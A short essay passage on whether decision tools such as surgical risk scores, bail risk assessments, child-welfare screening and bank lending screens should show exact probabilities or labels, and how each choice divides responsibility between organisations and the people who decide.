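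Showing exact values lets the person who may have to defend the decision judge how to weigh the possible errors. A surgeon who sees a 12% risk and operates can explain why that was high enough for this patient, whereas one who saw only "low" would have to defend a decision based partly on a cut-off that somebody else chose. The disadvantage is that two surgeons can apply different cut-offs to identical patients, and neither the hospital nor the patients will know unless the surgeons record the cut-offs they used.

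Labels can also make it unclear who is responsible. A judge can blame the legislature's advice for a bad release, while Allegheny County can say its screeners were free to disagree. That freedom may matter less when disagreeing is risky. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail killed someone. The calls came partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. A screener who worries about blame has a similar reason to investigate every "high-risk" family, even when the call suggests the children are safe.

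An organisation can divide the responsibility more clearly by showing the number next to its own threshold. A bank's screen might read "63%; we normally lend above 60%". The bank would then be responsible for the 60% threshold and for giving officers enough time to check each file. An officer who departed from the threshold would record the reason and be responsible for it.
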